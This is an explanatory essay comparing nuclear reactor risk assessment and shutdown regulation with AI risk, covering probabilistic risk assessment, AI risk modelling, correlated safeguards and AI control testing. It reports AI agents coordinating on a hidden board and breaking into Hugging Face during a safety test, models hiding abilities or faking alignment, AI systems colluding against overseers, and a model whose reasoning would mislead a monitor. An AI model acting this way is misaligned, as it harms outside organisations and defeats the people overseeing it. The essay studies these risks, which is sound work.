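Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a shutdown system would come too late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they use nuclear reactors to show why some engineering problems leave little room for error. A chain reaction is fast and amplifies itself, and operators can control it only within the narrow margin that delayed neutrons provide. Reactors also behave in complicated ways that can surprise their operators.

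At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods to keep the power up for a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods entered the core first and briefly sped up the reaction. The reactor exploded within seconds. A badly designed emergency shutdown, or scram, can therefore make an accident worse, even though it relies only on physical processes.

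Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AI would have the same dangerous features, especially if AI systems could improve themselves. They add that physicists understood reactors far better than anyone understands AI. An AI that became smarter than its developers might also hide its abilities until nobody could stop it, so the developers might have no chance to recover from a first mistake.

One reply is that a training run is much easier to stop than a chain reaction. Each step happens only if the developer's computers carry it out, and a paused run produces nothing like decay heat. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI had 60 days between the first message on its agents' hidden board and the break-in at Hugging Face. The process was slow enough for people to react, but OpenAI ran out of time because it did not understand the warning signs.

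Critics also argue that AI improves gradually enough for developers to learn from weaker models. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected in a review that the book's argument assumes a sudden jump in ability without properly defending it. Some evidence supports her. OpenAI noticed Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before releasing the model, and its tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

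These replies describe current AI better than the Chernobyl comparison does. But the Hugging Face attack began during a safety test, so testing can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Gradual progress helps only if people have time to study each model before the next arrives. If AI takes over more of the research, as Anthropic expects, that time will shrink, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument will become stronger.

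### Halting development everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superhuman AI by treaty. They suggest that nobody should have more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be willing to destroy data centres that break the ban. Aguirre would prohibit only a runaway process leading to superintelligence, and have governments manage the general AI systems that already exist. He thinks countries would have to agree on the prohibition, because a developer could otherwise move to a country without it.

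Such a halt would delay any medicines and other benefits that more capable AI might bring, and enforcing it against a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the delay and the risk of war because they expect human extinction otherwise. Somebody who thinks the risk of extinction is much lower would reasonably want a measure that does less harm and is easier to reverse.

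Voluntary appeals to pause AI training have had little effect. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of the leading companies did. The biologists' pause of 1974 was more successful, but it covered only a few kinds of experiment in a small academic field, and no large industry depended on them.

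By 2026, the companies were asking for coordination. After the Hugging Face attack, the leading developers joined a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier," and in September Altman and Amodei called for slower development. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime," according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by companies, supported by governments and international cooperation, but left concrete proposals for later. An agreement to slow down would be easier to reach than a ban, but it would still need a way to check compliance.

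### Who could order a stop?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required an off switch for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to promptly stop training and shut down every copy they controlled. The requirement did not cover copies held by others, which developers of open-weight models had said they could not shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it focused on the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

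The laws that followed are weaker on this point. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require an off switch. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and fine the company if it refuses.

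The AI Kill Switch Act would go further. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their most expensive models. Following a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Ignoring the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

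A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. This works like a scram, in which the reactor stops first and the operators find out afterwards whether it needed to. It also gives one official a lot of power over a company, so it matters that the company could appeal to a federal court and that the department would have to explain each order to Congress.

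The bill has large gaps. It applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would apparently not cover a prototype that only employees use. It also excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing." Lawyers could argue that a test ends when the agents escape from it. The department could widen some of the bill's definitions, but not its definition of an incident. As written, the bill might not have let the government shut down the model that attacked Hugging Face.

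## How is the risk of a reactor accident calculated?

Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways one could happen, estimating how often each should occur, and adding up the estimates. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). On average, the calculations for American plants give one accident with serious fuel damage per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world's reactors have had such accidents roughly ten times as often.

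### From a list of accidents to a calculation

The designers of early reactors relied on a list of "credible" accidents, the forerunners of today's design-basis accidents. Experts used their judgment to decide what belonged on the list, including a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the first full PRA, describes a 1953 attempt to calculate the risk instead. A statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, suggested estimating the chance of each small malfunction and mistake that could lead to a disaster, then combining the estimates. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not get realistic results. Neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and reactors, and nobody could think of every path to failure.

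The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted numbers that would reassure the public. Its 1957 study of a worst-case accident predicted alarming harm but gave no real estimate of the probability. Some experts had refused to offer one because any figure would imply that the probability could be known. An update in 1965 predicted even more harm because reactors had become larger. A contractor then put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC distrusted these figures and decided not to publish the update.

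In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC instead promised a new study and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Rasmussen planned to use fault trees, diagrams from the missile and aircraft industries that show how small failures combine into large ones. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met with him, was persuaded but wondered whether the agency dared to attempt such a study, according to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

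More than 50 people worked for three years on the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, and the final version came out in October 1975. The study covered two reactors and changed engineers' priorities. Designers had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and power cuts were more important. The team also estimated that accidents were more likely than experts had thought, but that most would do less harm.

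The summary was written with much more confidence than the calculations justified. It compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and earthquakes, whose frequencies are far better known. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones," according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. It also thought the team had badly underestimated its uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the results in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, arguing that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

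The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 did not contain that exact sequence, and the plant's design differed from the two it covered. But Rasmussen's team had warned about small leaks, and official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment. In 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every American plant to look for its weaknesses, and most did so with a PRA. Regulators in many other countries now require one.

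### A worked example

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They start with an initiating event, such as the loss of electricity from the grid, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each successive safeguard works.

Take a simplified plant with two backup generators, and suppose it loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average. Each generator fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If both fail, there is a 1-in-10 chance that staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. For now, assume that the generators fail independently, so both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases. The tree then has three outcomes:

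| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9999 | About once in 20 years |
| Both fail, but staff restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | About once in 220,000 years |
| Both fail, and the fuel overheats | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | Once in 2 million years |

The figure of 1 in 100 for each generator comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. A generator might not start (say 0.004), might start and then stop (0.003), or might be out for repairs (0.003). Any one of these is enough, so engineers connect them with an "or" gate. For small probabilities, they can simply add the numbers:

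0.004 + 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.01

The plant loses power only if both generator A and generator B fail. Engineers connect these two failures with an "and" gate in a fault tree and, if the failures are independent, multiply their probabilities. If both generators draw fuel from the same tank, an empty tank appears under both failures, and the tree shows that one fault can disable both generators.

A real PRA repeats this for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other initiating events, which produces thousands of sequences. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in serious fuel damage. Engineers can then calculate how often radioactive material would escape from the plant and how many people it would harm.

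### When backups fail together

Two generators can also fail for the same reason without sharing any equipment. A technician may make the same mistake on both, or both may have the same design flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction of each generator's failures, β (beta), has a shared cause that disables both. If each generator fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

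βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

so both generators fail about once in 900 demands, rather than once in 10,000. The core damage frequency in the example rises from once in 2 million years to about once in 185,000.

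Buying a third generator of the same type would barely help. Assuming any shared cause would disable all three, the chance of losing every generator is 0.001 + 0.009³, which is still about one in 1,000. Halving β to 0.05 would cut the chance of losing both original generators to about one in 1,700. The plant could try to do this by using different manufacturers, separate rooms and separate maintenance crews.

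The model's weakness is that its result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. A plant can test a generator hundreds of times, but shared failures are rare, and data from other plants may not apply. The model also does not identify what the shared cause would be.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an extreme example from the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had 13 backup generators. If each had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion per year. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

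### How safe is safe enough?

A calculated frequency is not much use to a regulator without something to compare it with. In 1986 the NRC decided that nuclear plants should add "no significant additional risk to life and health" for individual members of the public. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the two numerical objectives behind this phrase:

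- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer for other reasons.

Regulators usually translate these into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026).

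Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so the NRC mostly uses two simpler targets. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A large early release is one that happens before people nearby have evacuated and could kill some of them soon afterwards. A plant that just meets the first target will also meet the second if no more than a tenth of its core damage accidents lead to such a release.

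If every reactor just met the target of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, a country with 100 reactors would expect an accident every century, and a world with 400 would expect one every 25 years. Many countries therefore want new reactors to be ten times safer. The Netherlands sets a limit of one in a million for both old and new plants, while regulators in Germany and Sweden set no number.

The American goals also do not cover contaminated land, so a plant could meet them even if an accident would force a whole town to move permanently. In 2000 the NRC's staff recommended adding a statement about the environment, but the commissioners did not issue the revised policy. The goals also limit the risk to each person but not the number of people who could die in one accident. The Dutch rules address this by limiting the yearly chance of an accident that kills n people to 0.001/n². An accident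 that kills 100 people has to be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten, even though it is only ten times as deadly. This is a reasonable way to treat tail risk if a society finds one large disaster harder to bear than many small ones.

The numerical targets are not legal limits in the United States. The NRC intended them to support professional judgment rather than replace it.

### The calculations and the historical record

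Raju counts eight core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation up to the end of 2012. Three were at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Greifswald in East Germany. The table compares this record with the American target and with calculated frequencies.

| | Reactor-years per core damage accident |
|---|---|
| World record, eight accidents | 1,900 |
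| World record, counting Fukushima once | 2,500 |
| American record, one accident | 3,800 |
| NRC target | 10,000 |
| Average of recent American PRAs | 20,000 |
| Westinghouse's PRA for its AP1000 reactor | 2 million |

Other researchers get somewhat different rates because they disagree about which accidents to count. Rose and Sweeting, for example, estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years.

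Bad luck does not plausibly explain the gap for the world as a whole. If every reactor had been as safe as the average American PRA indicates, the expected number of accidents would have been

15,247 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.8

and the chance of six or more separate accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000.

The American record is much less clear. U.S. reactors had accumulated about 3,840 reactor-years, so the same rate would give an expected 0.19 accidents and about a 17% chance of at least one. Three Mile Island is therefore compatible with the calculated frequency, but also with one several times higher.

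NRC staff argue that the world average is a poor guide to any particular plant. It treats all reactors as identical, although Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones and some sites face much larger floods than others. It also treats a reactor in 1975 as equivalent to the same reactor after decades of repairs and new rules. In the mid-1990s, American plants' own studies implied a rate of about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, twice the recent average. The NRC attributes the decline since then partly to changes in the plants and partly to changes in the calculations.

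This explains some of the difference, but after every accident the industry can fix the cause and say that the accident no longer counts. That argument works only if the next accident will not have a new cause. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on the database they used. NRC staff inferred from smaller incidents that accident risk had declined in the United States, though their data left out earthquakes, floods and high winds.

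Raju goes further and concludes from the historical record that the manufacturers' figures are almost certainly wrong, even if safety has improved quickly. That conclusion is too strong for individual new designs. None of the eight accidents happened in an AP1000, and a reactor that cools itself without pumps could be much safer than its predecessors. But no long operating record supports Westinghouse's figure, and testing it directly would take millions of reactor-years.

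### What the calculations leave out

People make mistakes that are hard to put in a fault tree. Engineers can estimate how often an operator will forget to open a valve, but at Three Mile Island the operators turned off pumps the reactor needed because they misunderstood what was happening. WASH-1400 did not include such a sequence in its analysis of the most similar reactor. A confused operator can also make several wrong decisions in a row, so these errors are not independent.

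An analyst can also leave out a whole type of accident. WASH-1400 covered only reactors at full power, although plants regularly shut down for refuelling. A French study later found that under some conditions the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, partly because workers may have taken safety equipment apart for maintenance. Engineers had assumed that shutdown was much safer.

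The risk from fires, floods and earthquakes is especially difficult to calculate because they can damage many safeguards at once. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of which were important for safety. Rasmussen's team had time to add only a brief analysis of the fire. For earthquakes and tsunamis, the historical record is also too short to give a reliable frequency.

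Most PRAs also consider one reactor at a time, although several on the same site can fail together. Gordon and colleagues report that interest in calculating the risk for whole sites has grown since the Fukushima accident.

This method does not work for deliberate attacks. A saboteur with inside knowledge could choose a day when one generator is out for repairs, whereas a storm would hit on that day only by chance. Someone who cuts the grid connection and disables both generators makes three unlikely failures happen together, so multiplying their normal frequencies would be meaningless. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

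Even when a PRA includes the right events, its result can look more exact than it is. Westinghouse gave the AP1000's core damage frequency as 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, although NRC staff say uncertainties in PRA results can span orders of magnitude. The published ranges usually cover uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but not the chance that the model is wrong.

False confidence in a PRA can affect safety decisions. In 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio used its PRA to argue for delaying an inspection for cracks. The NRC estimated that a short delay would add about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage, and agreed to it. When workers inspected the reactor in 2002, they found that acidic water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the pressure vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC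 later calculated that the probability of core damage while the hole existed had been about 6 in 1,000. This was more than a thousand times the earlier figure, which had been calculated correctly but without considering such a hole.

### How engineers answer these objections

Supporters of PRA reply that its purpose is to organise what engineers know and show where a plant is weakest, not to predict the next accident. Engineers have far better data on individual parts than on meltdowns, because pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and similar pumps in different plants behave in similar ways. NRC studies have found that the failure rates in PRAs generally agree with operating experience. A fault tree can therefore give useful information about an accident that has never happened, which a historical average cannot do.

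Engineers also trust comparisons more than totals. If a plant wants to test a pump less often, they compare the core damage frequency before and after the change. Many of the errors affect both figures and partly cancel out. The NRC normally considers an increase small if it is less than one in a million per reactor-year. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, describes a similar comparison, used to work out how much it mattered that a safety pump was broken. In the example above, a plant with one broken generator would be about nine times as likely to lose all power after a grid failure.

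But the errors do not always cancel. If the analysts have left out the accident that a change makes more likely, they will calculate no increase in risk, as happened at Davis-Besse.

When a total is uncertain, the NRC compares the mean of the possible values with its targets, which gives some weight to the worst values. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency is between one in a million and one in 10,000, with a middle estimate of one in 100,000. If they use the usual bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly three times the middle estimate. The more uncertain they are, the further the mean rises above the middle estimate. It is sensible for greater uncertainty to count against a plant, but the mean reflects only the uncertainty that engineers have thought to include.

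The NRC protects against omissions mainly by not relying on PRA alone. Plants still have to meet the older engineering rules and have defence in depth, including a containment building and an evacuation plan, even if the estimated probability of an accident is extremely low. Some of these rules may cost more than they are worth, and PRA has helped to identify requirements that do little for safety. But the critics are right that a very low estimate is weak evidence of safety by itself. PRA is more convincing when engineers use it to find problems they can fix than when a company uses it to show that nothing needs fixing.

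## Can the risk of an AI system be calculated in the same way?

Nobody can yet calculate the total risk of a frontier AI model the way engineers calculate a reactor's. Researchers have estimated the risk from a few specific dangers, mainly cyberattacks, but for one type of ransomware attack, their highest estimate is about 200 times their lowest. Developers rely mostly on tests of what a model can do and on written arguments that it is safe enough.

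### What the method needs

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) requires a defined system, a list of the ways it can fail, a failure rate for each, and some limit on the harm that could follow. Frontier models only partly meet these requirements.

A reactor has drawings that show every pump and cable. An AI model's weights are just as definite after training, but what the model can do also depends on the tools and software that people connect to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the whole AI system rather than the model alone. Such an assessment is manageable for a customer service agent that can only look up orders and issue small refunds. It is much harder for a general-purpose model that thousands of companies build into products the developer never sees.

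Engineers can list a reactor's parts and ask how each could break, but nobody has a comparable list of what an AI model might do. Hacking is the best-documented area. The public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and stealing data. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. An incomplete list can still be useful. The first full reactor PRA missed whole types of accident but still showed engineers that small leaks mattered more than they had thought. *Dark Speculation* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can list the possible events. But adding up the risks on an incomplete list does not give the total risk.

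Developers can measure some failure rates by running a model many thousands of times. Anthropic in effect measured one such rate when six of its 141,006 hacking tests affected real organisations. But these rates may soon be out of date because a developer may replace its model within months, whereas a pump will probably fail about as often next year as this year. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in real use. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure whether a model can do something, not how often people will use it to cause harm. Records of real attacks often leave out whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it, which they need to know to estimate its effect.

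A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits how severe an accident can be. Analysts have no such limit for AI. A cyberattack might cost one company a few thousand dollars or cut off a city's electricity, and people who worry about losing control of AI consider human extinction the worst possible outcome.

Analysts also cannot check their results against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but an AI risk model is meant to help prevent the disasters that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately and identifying which uncertain inputs change the result most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the field "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

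### A worked example

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA to AI. Assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge and tools and trace how each could lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach multiplies the probability that a dangerous ability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these were 50%, 2% and 10% for a given year, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Assessors choose from broad bands because exact figures would overstate what they know, but two systems with quite different risks can end up in the same band.

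The nonprofit SaferAI has made a more detailed attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom. The researchers first estimated how much damage such gangs would cause each year without AI.

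| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack in this way | 10 | The size of known ransomware networks, narrowed down with industry reports and assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | A compromise between 150, based on workload, and 350 to 400, based on past successes and the income a gang needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | The researchers' judgment of nine steps, which a security expert reviewed |
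| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | Mostly surveys of victims, covering ransoms and recovery |

The expected damage is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining administrator rights (70%), exploring the network (85%), spreading through it (65%), collecting data (90%), staying in contact with the malware (90%), copying the data out (85%) and encrypting the files (80%). Each figure is the chance that a step works if the earlier steps worked, as in a reactor's event tree, so multiplying them is valid.

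The individual numbers are much less certain than the failure rate of a pump. To get from 700 gangs to 10, the researchers assumed that a little under a third have about ten members, 40% of those attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Published figures for data theft in ransomware attacks ranged from 30% to more than 90%, partly because they measure different things. Using 90% instead of 40% would more than double the final estimate. As a rough check, the result implies about $21 million a year in ransoms, which is plausible given that victims worldwide reportedly paid $813 million in 2024.

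Next, the researchers estimated how each quantity would change if the gangs had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and nine accepted. The experts covered only this ransomware scenario, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts for all nine scenarios.

With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers put the yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with a 5% chance that it would be lower and a 5% chance that it would be higher. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the most expensive outcomes.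 This apparent reduction looks like a flaw in the method, not a real effect of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Errors in the separate steps can also add up. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, so an analyst who underestimates AI's help with one step will tend to underestimate it with the others. If all nine steps were 10% more likely to succeed than the analyst thought, the chance of a successful attack would be

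1.1^9 ≈ 2.4

times as high. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat such quantities as independent, usually without good reason. Estimating the links is laborious, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

Like a reactor PRA, the calculation is more useful for comparisons than for totals. If companies halved the chance that malicious code runs, the expected damage would halve, even if the estimated number of gangs was badly wrong, as long as the gangs did not respond by attacking more often.

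### Numerical limits on AI risk

Several laws require developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they don't set an acceptable probability. California's SB 53 covers events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. By contrast, under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

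The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI with nuclear power and suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million per year. This is 10,000 times stricter than the American target for core damage, which makes sense because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.

However, copying a nuclear target can give almost any answer. The American goal for a plant's neighbours limits each person's risk of a quick death to about 1 in 2 million per year. Extinction would kill everybody, so the same limit would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2 million. The Dutch limit of 0.001/n² for accidents that kill n people would instead give

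0.001 ÷ (8 billion)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³

per year, which no analysis could ever demonstrate. A government would have to decide how much worse extinction is than a smaller disaster, and nuclear regulators never had to answer that question.

The more common objection is that experts disagree too much about AI for a limit to work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.9%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%. For comparison, the average American probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for nuclear reactors differs from the world's accident record by about a factor of ten.

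This disagreement matters less when the limit is very strict. LeCun's upper figure of 0.01%, spread over a century, is 1 in a million per year, which is still 100 times Russell's limit. A developer who cited it would fail, and nobody has evidence for a figure low enough to pass. In practice, the limit would ban frontier AI until somebody found a way to prove it safe. People who think developers should bear the burden of proof would welcome that, while those who think the danger is imaginary would object that no evidence could ever satisfy the rule.

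Limits on narrower harms, such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted ransomware, would be easier to apply. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies set such limits but use them mainly to decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, because direct estimates of risk are still unreliable. That seems sensible. Jackson and colleagues caution that a model covering only some scenarios tends to underestimate the total risk. An estimate above the limit is therefore a problem for the developer, but an estimate below it does not show that the system is safe.

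### Are layered safeguards independent?

A developer that cannot calculate the risk of a system can still add more safeguards. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents that mention defence in depth, according to the online magazine Foom. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether such safeguards would fail together. They compared seven techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

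1. Developers refuse to accept its cost or the loss of performance.
2. AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
3. A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
4. AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
5. Training in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
6. Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
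7. A model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | May fail in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
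| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, and possibly 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter activity inside the model that is linked to traits such as dishonesty | 3, 7 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and possibly 2 and 4 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger one | 1, 7 |

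The table follows Dung and Mai's summary. In their discussion, they also count extreme abilities as a problem for Scientist AI and say that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification.

Six of the seven techniques may fail if a model generalises dangerously from its safety training. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to today's training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because at least one of them should work in every condition except dangerous generalisation. But nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model or that developers can combine the two.

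Dung and Mai based these judgments on theory and earlier research, not new experiments, and call them exploratory. The table shows that a technique may fail, but not how often. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail for different reasons from the training techniques. This isn't guaranteed, because Mythos 5's own reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors.

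Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show why this matters. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is

0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still 1 in 10, and the last nine add nothing.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables all ten. The beta-factor model that engineers use for backup generators then gives

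0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 in 100. That is 100 million times worse than the independent case. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so most of the safeguards are redundant. Two would give about 1 in 55, three about 1 in 93, and no number of further safeguards would get below 1 in 100.

Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. These figures are only illustrative, but a developer that claims to have many layers of defence should be able to explain what could defeat them all at once.

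### Intelligent adversaries

When Foom's article appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary. Such an adversary can look for a way to defeat two safeguards at once, even if they have never failed together. The article's author accepted the criticism, and the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

The objection is right about failure rates from ordinary use, which do not predict sabotage of a reactor either. But security engineers routinely deal with intelligent opponents and still use layers of defense. They hire people to attack the whole system, assume the attacker knows how it works, and estimate how much time and money a successful attack would take. Redwood Research has applied this approach to AI by assuming that a model is trying to cause harm and asking a team of people to play the model's role.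 The results show whether the safeguards withstand the best attack the team can find, but they do not give a yearly probability of failure, and a future model may be a better attacker than the team.

Shared weaknesses also matter more against an adversary, who may have to find only one trick to defeat every safeguard. If each safeguard takes a different trick to defeat, the attacker has more work to do and the defenders have more chances to notice.

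### Safety cases for reactors

Regulators can also ask a company for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The operator writes the case, and the nuclear regulator examines it. The operator must keep it up to date as the plant changes, from design to dismantling.

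A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones. To argue that a reactor will stay cool after losing its connection to the grid, an operator might claim that the backup generators will start, that they have enough fuel, and that no single flood can disable them all. Test records, fuel measurements and flood maps would support these claims. The operator also has to explain why the evidence is good enough, for example why last year's tests are a good guide to how the generators will perform this year.

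British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable." According to *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa et al., 2025), an operator must show that it has taken every reasonable precaution and that the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test does not require a number, so the operator's written argument can cover things that are hard to quantify. But a plant could pass it and still be dangerous if further improvements were extremely expensive, so operators normally also use PRA to show that the risk is below numerical limits.

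### Safety cases for AI

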